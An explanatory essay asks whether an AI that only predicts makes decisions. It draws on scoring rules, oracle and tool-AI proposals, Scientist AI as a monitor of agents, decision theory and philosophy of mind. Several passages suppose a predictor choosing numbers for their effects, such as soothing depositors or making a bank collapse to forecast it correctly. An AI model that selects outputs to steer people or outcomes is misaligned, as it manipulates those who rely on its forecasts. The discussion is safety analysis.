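# Does a system that only predicts make decisions?

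## What is being asked, and what are a predictor, an output and a decision?

A predictor is a system that takes a question or a sequence and returns probabilities for the possible answers or continuations. Weather models are predictors, and so are language models, which compute a probability for each possible next word of a text. Some AI safety researchers want to build very capable AI that only predicts. They argue that such a system would be safe because it chooses nothing and so cannot pursue aims of its own. Their argument depends on what a decision is and whether producing a prediction can ever amount to making a decision.

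A hypothetical forecasting program could be set up in three ways. In the first, the program computes a probability, and the machine erases it before any person or other program can use it. In the second, the people of a town read the program's probability of rain tomorrow. They may carry umbrellas or move a picnic indoors, but nothing they do will change the weather. In the third, a bank's depositors read the program's probability that the bank will fail this month. A bank lends out most of what its depositors put in, so it cannot repay everybody at once. If the probability is high enough, the depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the rush can cause a bank to fail that would otherwise have survived.

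In which of these does the program decide anything?

Given the same question about the same bank, the sealed copy goes through the same steps to the same number. A common first answer is that the program decides only with the bank, because the outcome depends on the number only there. On this answer, whether a program decides can depend on whether its screen is plugged in. We don't usually talk about people that way, since someone who presses a lift button with no wire behind it has still decided to press it.

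Perhaps, then, whether a system makes decisions depends on what goes on inside it, and the answer is the same for all three arrangements. People who hold this view disagree about what the answer is. Some find it obvious that the program does arithmetic and the depositors decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, took nearly the opposite view of any very intelligent question-answerer. He argued that such a system needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to find out and pick one answer from an enormous space of possible ones. If so, the sealed machine would make decisions too. But his argument is about superintelligent systems that improve their own code, and it applies less easily to a program that runs through a fixed calculation and stops. He also allowed that one could quibble about the word "goal", as long as one accepted that the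 system was doing a powerful search.

The same essay raises a problem with the word "sealed", because no physical machine has zero effects on its surroundings. A computer's moving electrons and spinning hard drive, for example, exert a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room. A sealed predictor is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface, and is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a real machine.

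### How to grade a forecast

The program's output is a probability distribution, a list of the possible answers with a probability for each, adding up to 1. The list might be 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. The outcome is whether it then rains. Much of the confusion about predictors comes from failing to distinguish the output from the outcome.

Compare the program with a reader of its forecast who minds getting soaked five times as much as carrying an umbrella. Economists would express this with utilities, numbers for how much she values each outcome, such as −5 for getting soaked, −1 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for staying dry without it. An option's expected value is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the forecast gives a 0.7 probability of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × −5 = −3.5, and taking it has an expected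 value of −1, so she takes it. If the forecast had been 0.1, leaving it at home would have had an expected value of −0.5, and she would have left it.

She clearly decides, because she has two options, cares how things turn out, and chooses based on what she expects to follow from each option. The program has less than this. It has a policy, meaning a rule that maps what a system observes to what it outputs, but so does a printed multiplication table, and few people would say the table decides that seven eights are fifty-six. If the program has options at all, they are presumably the numbers it could have returned.

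When people look for something in a program that amounts to caring how things turn out, they usually point to its score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the oldest way of grading probabilities, squared error, to Brier in 1950. For a rain forecast, rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the loss is the square of the difference between that number and the reported probability. A lower loss is better.

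Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, then with probability 0.7 it rains and she loses 0.3² = 0.09, and with probability 0.3 it stays dry and she loses 0.7² = 0.49. Her expected loss is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is 0.04 higher.

In general, if her belief is p and her report is r, her expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the weather as she sees it, which her report cannot change. The second term is a penalty for the gap between her belief and her report, and it is zero only when r = p. She therefore gets the best expected grade only by reporting her real probability. A grading method with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

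Plausible-looking methods can lack the property. Grade the same forecaster by plain absolute error, without the squaring, and she does best by claiming certainty.

| Report, when she believes 0.7 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These rules matter for AI because people also use them to make predictors. In training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts a program's internal numbers to lower its loss on examples with known answers. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that lowering the average of a proper score over the data pushes the model's probabilities towards the real frequencies. In deployment, people use the finished program.

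The arithmetic is the same as for the human forecaster, but its interpretation is different. Writers on scoring rules talk of incentives for honesty, which makes sense for a forecaster who has a belief, could report something else, and stands to gain or lose. A program under training may have no belief separate from its report, in which case it has nothing to be honest or dishonest about. The training procedure uses the loss to change the program, but it does not follow that the finished program is trying to keep its loss low.

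The derivation also treats p as fixed while r varies, and this doesn't hold for the bank. Once depositors read r and react, p changes with r, so the report affects the uncertainty term p(1 − p). If a high r frightens depositors into withdrawing and makes the bank's failure almost certain, that term falls close to zero. The proof that honesty scores best therefore no longer applies.

### Proposals for an AI that only predicts

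The idea of a superintelligence that only answers questions was already circulating when the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended it on a mailing list in December 2005. He called the system an Oracle. The idea appealed to him because an Oracle's goal looked easier to write down than the goal of remaking the world well. The Oracle would aim to find the most accurate answer it could in five seconds, using specified circuits and sources, and print ten pages. It was supposed to be safe because it was allowed to do so little in pursuing that goal.

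In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the proposal its standard definition, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The word "except" implies that answering is a kind of acting. They also analysed ways of controlling such a system and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in May 2012 that this discussion started from the wrong picture. His example, in the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He called such software a tool rather than an agent. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his more exact version, in which both calculate which action would maximise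 some parameter, but an agent then executes that action while a tool summarises the calculation for a user.

In the calculating step, which both programs share, the tool ranks the options and finds the best one. Karnofsky's tool therefore makes a decision if deciding means settling on the best option, but not if deciding also requires carrying it out. A pure predictor does less than either program, because it attaches probabilities to events and need not rank actions. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) challenged the summarising step. He argued that a system that has to leave its user with accurate beliefs must predict how the user will take each possible explanation and then select among what he called "explanation-actions". On that description, displaying the summary is itself an action, which the system chooses for its effect on the user.

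The most developed current version is Scientist AI, from a group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that explains the world from observations without acting in it, and they argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. They recognize the bank problem, giving the example of an election forecast that influences the election. One of their remedies is to ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it has no influence. More recently, *AI Safety* (2026) would use the predictor to supervise AI agents by estimating the likely consequences of their proposed actions.

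### Having effects, representing them and selecting for them

These proposals all distinguish predicting from acting, but they draw the line in different places. The distinction involves at least three separate questions: whether a system's outputs have effects, whether the system represents those effects, and whether it selects its outputs because of them.

Effects are the easiest to establish, but by themselves they are little evidence that a system makes decisions. Captains use printed tide tables to choose when to leave harbour, and nobody thinks the tables make decisions. Gwern points out that even Google Maps, the model of a harmless tool, changes the traffic it reports on, because thousands of drivers follow its directions. It also matters whether a forecast affects the event it predicts. The bank forecast does, whereas the rain forecast affects umbrella sales and picnics but not the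 rain, so the scoring argument above still holds for it.

A system represents its effects if its calculation includes what its output will cause. Two programs might forecast bank failures, one using only the banks' accounts and the other also counting the withdrawals its own published forecast will set off. The second will be more accurate when people read its forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats this as just more prediction, because an honest predictor can forecast the effects of its own deployed outputs without choosing those outputs to bring about a preferred result.

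Selection is the one that worries people, and it is hard to define. A program that selects would rank the possible numbers by their effects. It might return 0.01 because that keeps the bank open, or 0.99 because that makes a collapse certain and therefore easy to predict correctly. A system doesn't select for effects just because its output depends on them. The better of the two bank programs takes into account the withdrawals its output would cause, but only because they bear on what the right number is.

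Predicting and deciding are clearly separate only when the evidence allows a single correct number. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a trusted oracle forecasting the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either prediction would come true if announced, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, sees the danger in this choice among answers that would each come true, and wants to remove it. He doesn't object to the oracle's influence, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers.

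The three questions can have different answers. Suppose engineers train a forecaster in a bank lobby, rewarding it whenever depositors stay calm, and then seal it off. Its outputs no longer have any effects, but it may well keep producing numbers that would soothe depositors. Or suppose they train fifty simple forecasters, none with any model of depositors, and keep the one whose banks stayed open. Its numbers were selected for their effects, although nothing in the program represents those effects. It is debatable whether the program did the selecting or only the engineers did.

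The mathematics doesn't always show whether a system is predicting or deciding, either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares the familiar picture of an agent as something that maximises utility with one from theoretical neuroscience that treats an agent as an active predictor. In the second picture, a goal is itself a probability distribution, and revising a belief and choosing an action are both ways of minimising quantities built from surprise.

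The supervising job planned for Scientist AI shows why selection matters. An AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor returns a probability that the patch will do harm, and a few lines of ordinary code compare it with a threshold and either block the patch or let it through. The number has effects, since it can block the patch. The system will often represent those effects too, because in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues the predictor also estimates the harm of releasing an answer. They claim only that the predictor does not select its numbers for their effects. They support this with a theoretical argument about how such a system would come out of training, but they have specified parts of the system only as requirements and have not yet built them. Someone who holds that the predictor decides whether the patch goes in has to explain what options it had if the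 evidence left only one number to return.

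## What must be true of a system before decision theory says it decides?

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose. Its standard form needs three inputs: probabilities, utilities and a set of options. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that all three are easy to find at a roulette table. The symmetry of the wheel gives the probabilities, the payouts give the utilities, and the bets the house allows are the options. Outside such cases, philosophers have written a great deal about probabilities and utilities but much less about options. *Options as mentalia* (2026) still describes work on options as scarce.

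Decision theory needs a separate account of which propositions are an agent's options, because expected utility can't determine this. In Hedden's example, the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but nobody ought to bring it about now, because nobody can. Decision theory therefore yields no verdict on a predictor until someone specifies what else the predictor could have done.

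### What an agent chooses

In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives the example of a walker who finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating it is the function that pairs "blueberry" with a pleasant taste and "tutsan" with poisoning. Leaving it is the function that pairs both states with going without. The walker chooses between these functions, but has no choice about which state she is in.

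In 1965, Richard Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. On his account, the walker is part of nature, and her act is one more fact about the world. Choosing an option means making a proposition true, such as "I eat a berry from this bush".

The main theories also differ in which probabilities they use to calculate an option's expected utility. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, treating it as evidence about whatever usually goes with it. Causal decision theory uses an intervention, which sets the act from outside so that it is no evidence about its causes.

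- Evidential: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)
- Causal: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) U(o)

Here a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the utility of each. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that the earliest versions of the causal theory were stated in terms of what would happen if the agent acted, with little mention of causes. Philosophers still argue about how such counterfactuals are related to causation.

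The formulas rank the options differently in Newcomb's problem, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses to compare the theories. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A forecaster who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she predicted that you would take it alone. If you condition on your act, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If you intervene on your act, the chance that the million is there stays the same whatever you do, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

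In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) change what an agent chooses. They argue that she should think of herself as choosing the output of a mathematical function that she is computing. Other things, such as a psychological twin, may compute the same function, and a good forecaster has an accurate model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the forecaster to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. Their agent takes one box because, if her function outputs "one box", the forecaster will almost certainly have predicted it.

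*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends functional decision theory in a leading philosophy journal, but the theory remains a minority view. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that most academic decision theorists do not take it seriously. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent, arguing that people who take only one give up a guaranteed $1,000.

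### Does a predictor have options?

A program that runs a fixed calculation on fixed inputs can return only one number, so it seems to have no options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same difficulty for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent takes only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones it never takes.

Schwarz thinks decision theory needs only a weak sense of "can", in which a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. At a junction on a hike, you can go left or right in this sense, because your beliefs and desires settle which way you go. If you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you believe or want, so avoiding the ground is not an available decision. This sense of "can" is compatible with determinism, and engineers routinely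 apply decision theory to machines whose behaviour they could work out in advance.

Schwarz requires a decision that depends on desires as well as beliefs and then causes the act. Sensitivity to one's mental state isn't enough for him, because some change in his state of mind would make him believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, yet he can't believe it at will. The rain program returned 0.7 and would have returned 0.3 with a different barometer reading. But its number varies with the evidence and with nothing resembling a desire, so it is more like his belief about Sydney than like a turn at the junction. To show that the program had options, one would have to find something else in it that could have changed its number while the evidence stayed the same.

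Philosophers also disagree about how to describe an agent's options. In Hedden's main example, a hiker called Jane reaches a fast-flowing creek. She can ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. He argues that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He thinks only decisions meet all three requirements, so Jane's option is deciding to ford the creek.

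Schwarz thinks this is roughly right but too coarse. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and so chooses among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. The marksman couldn't describe most of those positions, and he doesn't separately think "I decide to do this" for each one.

Schwarz's alternative comes from robotics. A robot can send its motors various commands, and each command has a label in its probability model. The labels don't describe anything, so the robot has to learn what tends to follow from each one, for example that a certain command moves it left 80% of the time, and less often on a slippery floor. These labels are the robot's options. An agent that had no idea how the consequences of two labels differed would have, in Schwarz's words, "no basis for choosing one over the other".

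This account fits predictors well, because their possible outputs could serve as the labels. But the rain program lacks the rest of the model. It has a probability for rain, but none for what would happen if it returned 0.7 or 0.3.

A sealed program does not gain control over the weather because its output appears in a true sentence about the weather. David Lewis defined options as the most specific propositions an agent can make true at will. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that if he can raise his hand at will, he can also make it true that he raises his hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Similarly, a sealed program that returns 0.7 on a rainy day makes the sentence "The program returned 0.7 and it rained" true, although it had no influence on the rain.

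### When no output makes a difference

Suppose the sealed program does have options, namely all the numbers from 0 to 1, and that it values a dry day at 10 and a wet day at 0. If the chance of rain is 0.7, its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 = 3 whether it returns 0.7 or 0.1.

A predictor is sealed if P(o | do(r)) = P(o) for every report r and every outcome o. The causal formula then becomes EU(r) = Σ P(o) U(o), and the right-hand side doesn't contain r. Every report therefore has the same expected utility, so the theory recommends none over the others.

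Savage's and Jeffrey's theories differ on whether a sealed predictor, whose output affects nothing, makes a trivial decision or none at all. For Jeffrey, "the program returns 0.7" and "the program returns 0.1" are different but equally desirable propositions, so the program is like a shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup. Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes. Whatever the state, returning 0.7 and returning 0.1 have the same outcome, so they are the same act. On his definition, the predictor has only one option and therefore nothing to decide.

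Hedden's requirements for claims about what an agent ought to do also favour "no decision". He wants such claims to guide the agent, support criticism of her, and help others predict her. A complete tie provides no guidance for the program, no grounds for criticising any output, and no help in predicting which one it will return, even though it will return 0.7 every time it gets the same evidence. In the shopper's case, the theory at least explains why she left with soup.

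The argument assumes that the program's utilities concern outcomes and not the report itself. Jeffrey's framework allows an agent to value giving an accurate answer for its own sake. If the program valued a low squared error, it would do better by returning 0.7 than 0.9 even if the machine were sealed. Schwarz rules this out in his own model by assuming that agents put no basic value on the options themselves. Whether a real program values its reports in this way depends on what it computes.

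### Buttons with the cables cut

The strongest case against tying decisions to effects is that a person can decide while being wrong about what her action will do. Suppose an engineer has two buttons during a flood. She believes the left one will send the river over empty farmland and the right one will send it into a village, but she doesn't know that workmen have cut the cables to both. When she presses the left button, she has made a decision, even though the button has no effect on the river.

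If we use the real probabilities, her two options tie, just as the sealed program's reports do. If we use the probabilities she believed, and she values the flooded farmland at −10 and the flooded village at −1,000, pressing the left button is better by 990. She plainly decided, and it would be strange to say otherwise because she later learned about the cables.

Hedden's work supports this verdict. In one of his examples, your friend has a headache, and you have some pills that you justifiably believe are painkillers but that are really rat poison. In one sense of "ought", you ought to give her the pills. In another, Jane and her double have exactly the same beliefs and desires, but the double faces a creek that she can't cross. Hedden holds that the two women have the same options because they are in the same mental state. By the same reasoning, an engineer with live cables and an engineer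 with cut ones face the same decision.

In a similar example from Schwarz, someone isn't certain that a button controls the light. Turning on the light by pressing the button isn't one of his options, because he has to consider what happens if the button does something else. Likewise, the engineer chooses to press the left button, or to decide to press it, and she could do that even if the cables were cut.

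MacDermott, Fox and colleagues get a different result in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their mathematical measure of goal-directedness is how much better than random guessing you can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is trying to maximise a given utility. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score for wanting cheese is 0.19. If it always does, its score is 0.69, the highest possible with two choices. They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. If going left or right made no difference to whether the mouse got cheese, supposing that it wanted cheese wouldn't help you predict which way it would go.

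Zero seems to be the right score for the sealed rain program on any goal about the weather, but it seems wrong for the engineer. If the model describes the real wiring, she scores zero for wanting to spare the village, even though knowing that she wants to spare it would let us predict which button she presses. The measure would work for her if the model described the situation as she believes it to be. So deciding apparently depends on the effect an agent expects to have, which may differ from its actual effect.

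Deciding may not require expecting an effect. If the engineer knew about the cables, she could still press the left button out of boredom, but it's less clear whether she could decide to spare the village by pressing it. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, as Hedden presents it, you can't decide to do something if you believe that the decision would fail. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed. She thought that a prisoner on his way to interrogation can decide not to betray his comrades even if he knows that he will break under torture.

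Sealing a predictor cuts its cables but doesn't remove any calculation it already makes about the effects of its outputs. A sealed program that works out which number would calm a bank's depositors, and returns it, is in the same position as the engineer. The rain program is not in that position, and connecting it to a public display wouldn't change that.

### A copy in another building

Even the claim that an output has no effect depends on the decision theory. Suppose a sealed program and a copy of it in another building receive the same question, and each answers "high" or "low". Before they run, both answers are equally likely. People act on the copy's answer, and the outcome is worth 10 if it is "high" and 2 if it is "low". The copy always shows the result it computes. The sealed program runs on a machine with a fault that flips its output one time in ten, so the two outputs match 90%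 of the time.

Causal theory treats the sealed machine's output as set from outside, with no effect on the copy. The copy is still equally likely to output "high" or "low", so each of the sealed machine's options is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Evidential theory treats the sealed machine's output as evidence about the copy's output, so "high" is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and "low" is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Functional theory evaluates the output of the function that both machines compute. If that output is "high", the copy outputs "high" and the outcome is worth 10. If it is "low", the outcome is worth 2. The fault makes no difference here, because nobody reads the sealed machine's output.

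| Theory | What it evaluates | Value of "high" | Value of "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Setting the sealed machine's output | 6 | 6 |
| Evidential | Learning the sealed machine's output | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Functional | Fixing the output of the shared function | 10 | 2 |

Sealing therefore guarantees a tie only under causal decision theory, and only with an ordinary physical idea of causation. MacDermott and colleagues show that when two agents share source code, intervening on your policy could mean changing what the code does in your machine or changing what it does wherever it runs. The sealed program influences nothing on the first, physical reading, but it influences its copy on the second. *Embedded Agency* describes the same choice as where to draw the boundary around "yourself".

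Both ways of finding an influence in the sealed room have problems. Functional decision theory requires working out what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output on the same input, which is like working out what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. *Embedded Agency* lists this kind of reasoning as an open problem.

Evidential decision theory risks treating correlation as influence. In a well-known example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking is harmless. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though quitting doesn't lower its risk of cancer.

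This problem is especially awkward for predictors because a good forecast correlates with what it forecasts. Dry days tend to follow low numbers from the rain program. If the program valued dry days and reasoned from that correlation alone, it would return low numbers to try to bring about dry weather.

The evidential formula that MacDermott and colleagues give prevents this by also conditioning on what the agent has observed. Once the program has taken its barometer reading into account, its own output tells it nothing more about the rain. But if it knows that its output is a fixed function of the reading, every other output has probability zero, and the formula then requires dividing by zero. (Some philosophers doubt that an agent can have probabilities for its own acts in the first place.)

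Whether a particular machine decides depends less on which decision theory is correct than on which one, if any, describes the machine's calculation. A sealed program that doesn't account for its copy has no reason to favour "high", even if functional theory is right about what the program ought to do.

### Where the utilities would come from

The calculations so far assigned utilities to the sealed program. Economists often derive people's utilities from their choices. They assume, as Schwarz describes in *Objects of revealed preference*, that you prefer one thing to another if you are disposed to take it when both are available. If these dispositions are consistent enough, a utility function can represent them.

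The idea of measuring utilities through preferences between gambles goes back to Frank Ramsey and to Savage. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea and tea to water, and we set the utility of coffee at 1 and of water at 0. If you are indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, tea has a utility of 0.7 for you.

We can't infer preferences from the choices of a system that never chooses between outcomes. The sealed program would have got the same thing whether it returned 0.7 or 0.1, so its output doesn't show a preference between a dry day and a wet one. One could reply that dispositions are enough, even if the program never gets to act on them. A reasonable test would be to connect the program to something, vary what depends on its answer while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the number changes. If it changes, the program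 probably had the disposition while it was sealed, but if it stays the same, we still have no sign of a preference.

Even then, somebody has to identify an agent's choices and the alternatives before the method can be used to infer what the agent wants. The method therefore can't establish that the agent was choosing.

Without that restriction, anything can have a utility function. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky conceding that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps's actions, "as to any set of actions". One such function assigns 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Google Maps then maximises its utility perfectly, as does a printed tide table or a falling person. The function explains nothing, because you have to know the behaviour before you can write the function.

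MacDermott and colleagues try to avoid this by counting a utility function only to the extent that it predicts behaviour better than chance. This rules out many bad candidates, but the function from the recipe predicts behaviour perfectly, so it would get the highest possible score if their method allowed it. To exclude it, an investigator has to specify beforehand what the utility may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

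### Four conditions for a decision

Together these cases suggest four conditions that a system might have to meet before its output counts as a decision:

1. **Several options.** Some change in the system, apart from a change in its evidence, would have led to a different output.
2. **A represented difference.** Its calculation includes something that differs from one option to another.
3. **An evaluation.** It ranks the options by that difference.
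4. **Selection because of the evaluation.** It produces the output it does because of the ranking, so a different ranking would have produced a different output.

The engineer meets all four conditions even with her cables cut, while a tide table meets none of them. The shopper faced with identical tins fails the second condition when she reaches for the left one, but meets it when she chooses soup over bread. Anyone who thinks taking the left tin was a decision will want a weaker second condition.

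Google Maps is harder to place. Karnofsky describes it as scoring several routes and displaying the best, which would seem to meet every condition if the routes were its own options. But the routes are options for the driver, and Google Maps' options are the things it could display. Karnofsky doesn't say that it works out what would happen if it displayed one route instead of another.

The conditions can also separate two sealed programs that always give the same answer. Suppose both have worked out that the chance of rain is 0.7. One returns that number. The other calculates the expected squared error of every possible report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and returns the report with the lowest error, which is also 0.7. If someone changed its error measure to absolute error, it would return 1 on the same evidence. Only the second program has candidate reports, a calculated difference between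 them, a ranking, and an output that depends on the ranking.

The searching program, though, compares its options only by a score that nobody will ever give it. One could deny that this is a decision by requiring that the difference a system represents between its options concern something outside the machine. The searching program would then fail, but a sealed program that picks its number to calm depositors would still pass, even though no depositor will ever see the number.

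## Can something that never acts still decide inwardly?

The searching program produces a number, even if nobody reads it, but philosophers have imagined minds that produce nothing at all. The best known are the Weather Watchers, from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994). They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the surface of their planet, who are very interested in the local weather. They feel the cold, believe that a storm is coming and hope that it will miss them. But they can't move or speak, and they aren't disposed to, because their bodies lack the equipment for any behaviour.

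Weather Watchers differ from people with paralysis because they have no dispositions to act. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that a paralysed person keeps these dispositions and is frustrated partly because she cannot act on them.

Strawson was attacking the idea that wanting something means being disposed to act to get it. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks the attack succeeds, because people want plenty of things they don't expect to influence, such as sunshine or a win for their team. He adds the case of a mother who wants her child to apologise without her prompting, and who would make that impossible by stepping in.

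Strawson's own account ties wanting to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley thinks it repeats the mistake it was meant to correct, which is generalising from what is typical of humans. An office cleaner can want to empty your bin without looking forward to it. On Roughley's account, to want something is to have an attitude that one could express as "Let it be the case that …". He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost all capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. They would need beliefs, because wanting something to be so requires some idea of things being so.

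Neither kind of watcher decides anything about the weather. They rank a dry day above a wet one, but they have no options to choose between. Still, Strawson took away only their public behaviour, which Milligan notes does not include actions such as mental arithmetic. Under the story's terms, a Weather Watcher could still do sums in its head or choose which cloud to think about.

That conclusion is harder to extend to a sealed program. In the same book, Strawson defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and he holds that only mental beings have mental properties. One of his examples is a box with a round hole and a square hole, which sorts shapes correctly but experiences nothing. He says he is expounding an intuition, not giving an argument. If he is right, a predictor without experience has no beliefs or desires, and presumably makes no decisions, however elaborate its calculations.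 Roughley's account is easier for a machine to satisfy, because it requires beliefs and standards but no pleasure or displeasure.

### Can there be beliefs and desires without behaviour?

Some versions of functionalism are compatible with the Weather Watchers having mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Only one of those three relations involves behaviour. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes each type of mental state as a disposition both to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states. A watcher's hope for sun could make it notice gaps in the cloud, daydream about a dry afternoon and feel disappointed when the rain starts. A functionalist who thinks enough of these inner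 connections are sufficient for hope can accept that the watcher hopes.

Strict behaviourists can't accept this. Hilary Putnam had already given them a similar problem with his Super-Spartans, who feel pain but are too proud to wince or groan. An article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy gives the usual defence, which is that someone can be disposed to behave in a certain way without ever doing so. This may work for the Super-Spartans, who are suppressing their reactions to pain, but the Weather Watchers have no behaviour to suppress. A better defence is to count dispositions to think and feel as well as to act, as Owens (2014) does. A Weather Watcher has plenty of dispositions to think and feel. The blog post *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017) questions whether any well-known philosopher held the strict view.

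One could also argue that the watchers do have dispositions to act, because they would shelter from the storm if they had legs. According to Milligan, Strawson rules this out by requiring that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition not include turning that thing into an agent. For example, Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a pile of the same chemicals is not, even though it would applaud if somebody arranged it into a copy of him.

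Milligan wants a stricter rule that also excludes changes in someone's beliefs about what is desirable, or about which actions would bring it about. Gandhi, for example, would have tried to commit murders if he had come to think murder desirable and had seen an opportunity, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition. Someone who would act only after such a change in belief has, at most, a disposition to acquire the disposition. According to Milligan, Smith (1998) considered this distinction a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*.

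The quibble affects the earlier test for hidden preferences, in which investigators connect a sealed program to something and see whether its numbers change. Connecting a display changes only the program's surroundings, so the test satisfies Strawson's rule. But the investigators may also have to tell the program that depositors now read its output. That changes its beliefs about what its output can cause, so under Milligan's rule a new number wouldn't show that the sealed program was already disposed to soothe depositors. It could still be evidence that the program wanted them calm, since Milligan thinks desires can exist without dispositions to act.

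Donald Davidson set a more demanding condition in his essay "Thought and Talk". According to Wright's (1978) review, the essay's main thesis is that no creature can have thoughts unless it can interpret the speech of others. Wright finds it slightly paradoxical that even intelligent animals would then have no thoughts. The Weather Watchers never speak, but the condition only requires understanding speech, so a watcher that could follow the conversation of passing travellers might meet it.

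Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues, which gave the sealed rain program zero, takes a similar approach. The Weather Watchers have no behaviour to predict, so on a strict reading they believe nothing. Dennett is also wary of such thought experiments. In *Consciousness Imagined*, he allows that they achieve something when they help people conceive of possibilities that more systematic methods can then confirm, but behavioural tests can't confirm anything about a Weather Watcher.

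A sealed computer is easier to study, because engineers can record its calculations even if nothing receives its output. If they could predict its next calculation by supposing that it wanted an accurate forecast, they would be applying Dennett's method for predicting outward behavior to the steps inside the machine.

### Intelligent trees

Deciding to do one thing in order to bring about another requires a concept of cause. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Michael Dummett thought that our concept of cause is closely connected to intentional action, and that we could only have arrived at causal beliefs by starting from cases where the cause was our own voluntary action. Yet he was inclined to think that observers who never act, "a kind of intelligent tree", could have some concept of cause, though a different one from ours.

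Dummett described a world that runs backwards to show what the trees could notice. A sapling shrinks to a pip, and an apple forms around the pip out of material in the soil. The apple rolls along the ground, gathers speed, bounces higher and snaps onto a branch. If the trees tried to explain each event by what came before it, they would find endless coincidences, such as molecules in the soil repeatedly happening to push the apple towards the one tree it was going to join. They would do better to explain events by what comes afterwards, though in our world earlier causes would serve them better. Dummett concluded that the direction of causation has a basis in how things happen, and that observers could discover it without intervening in anything.

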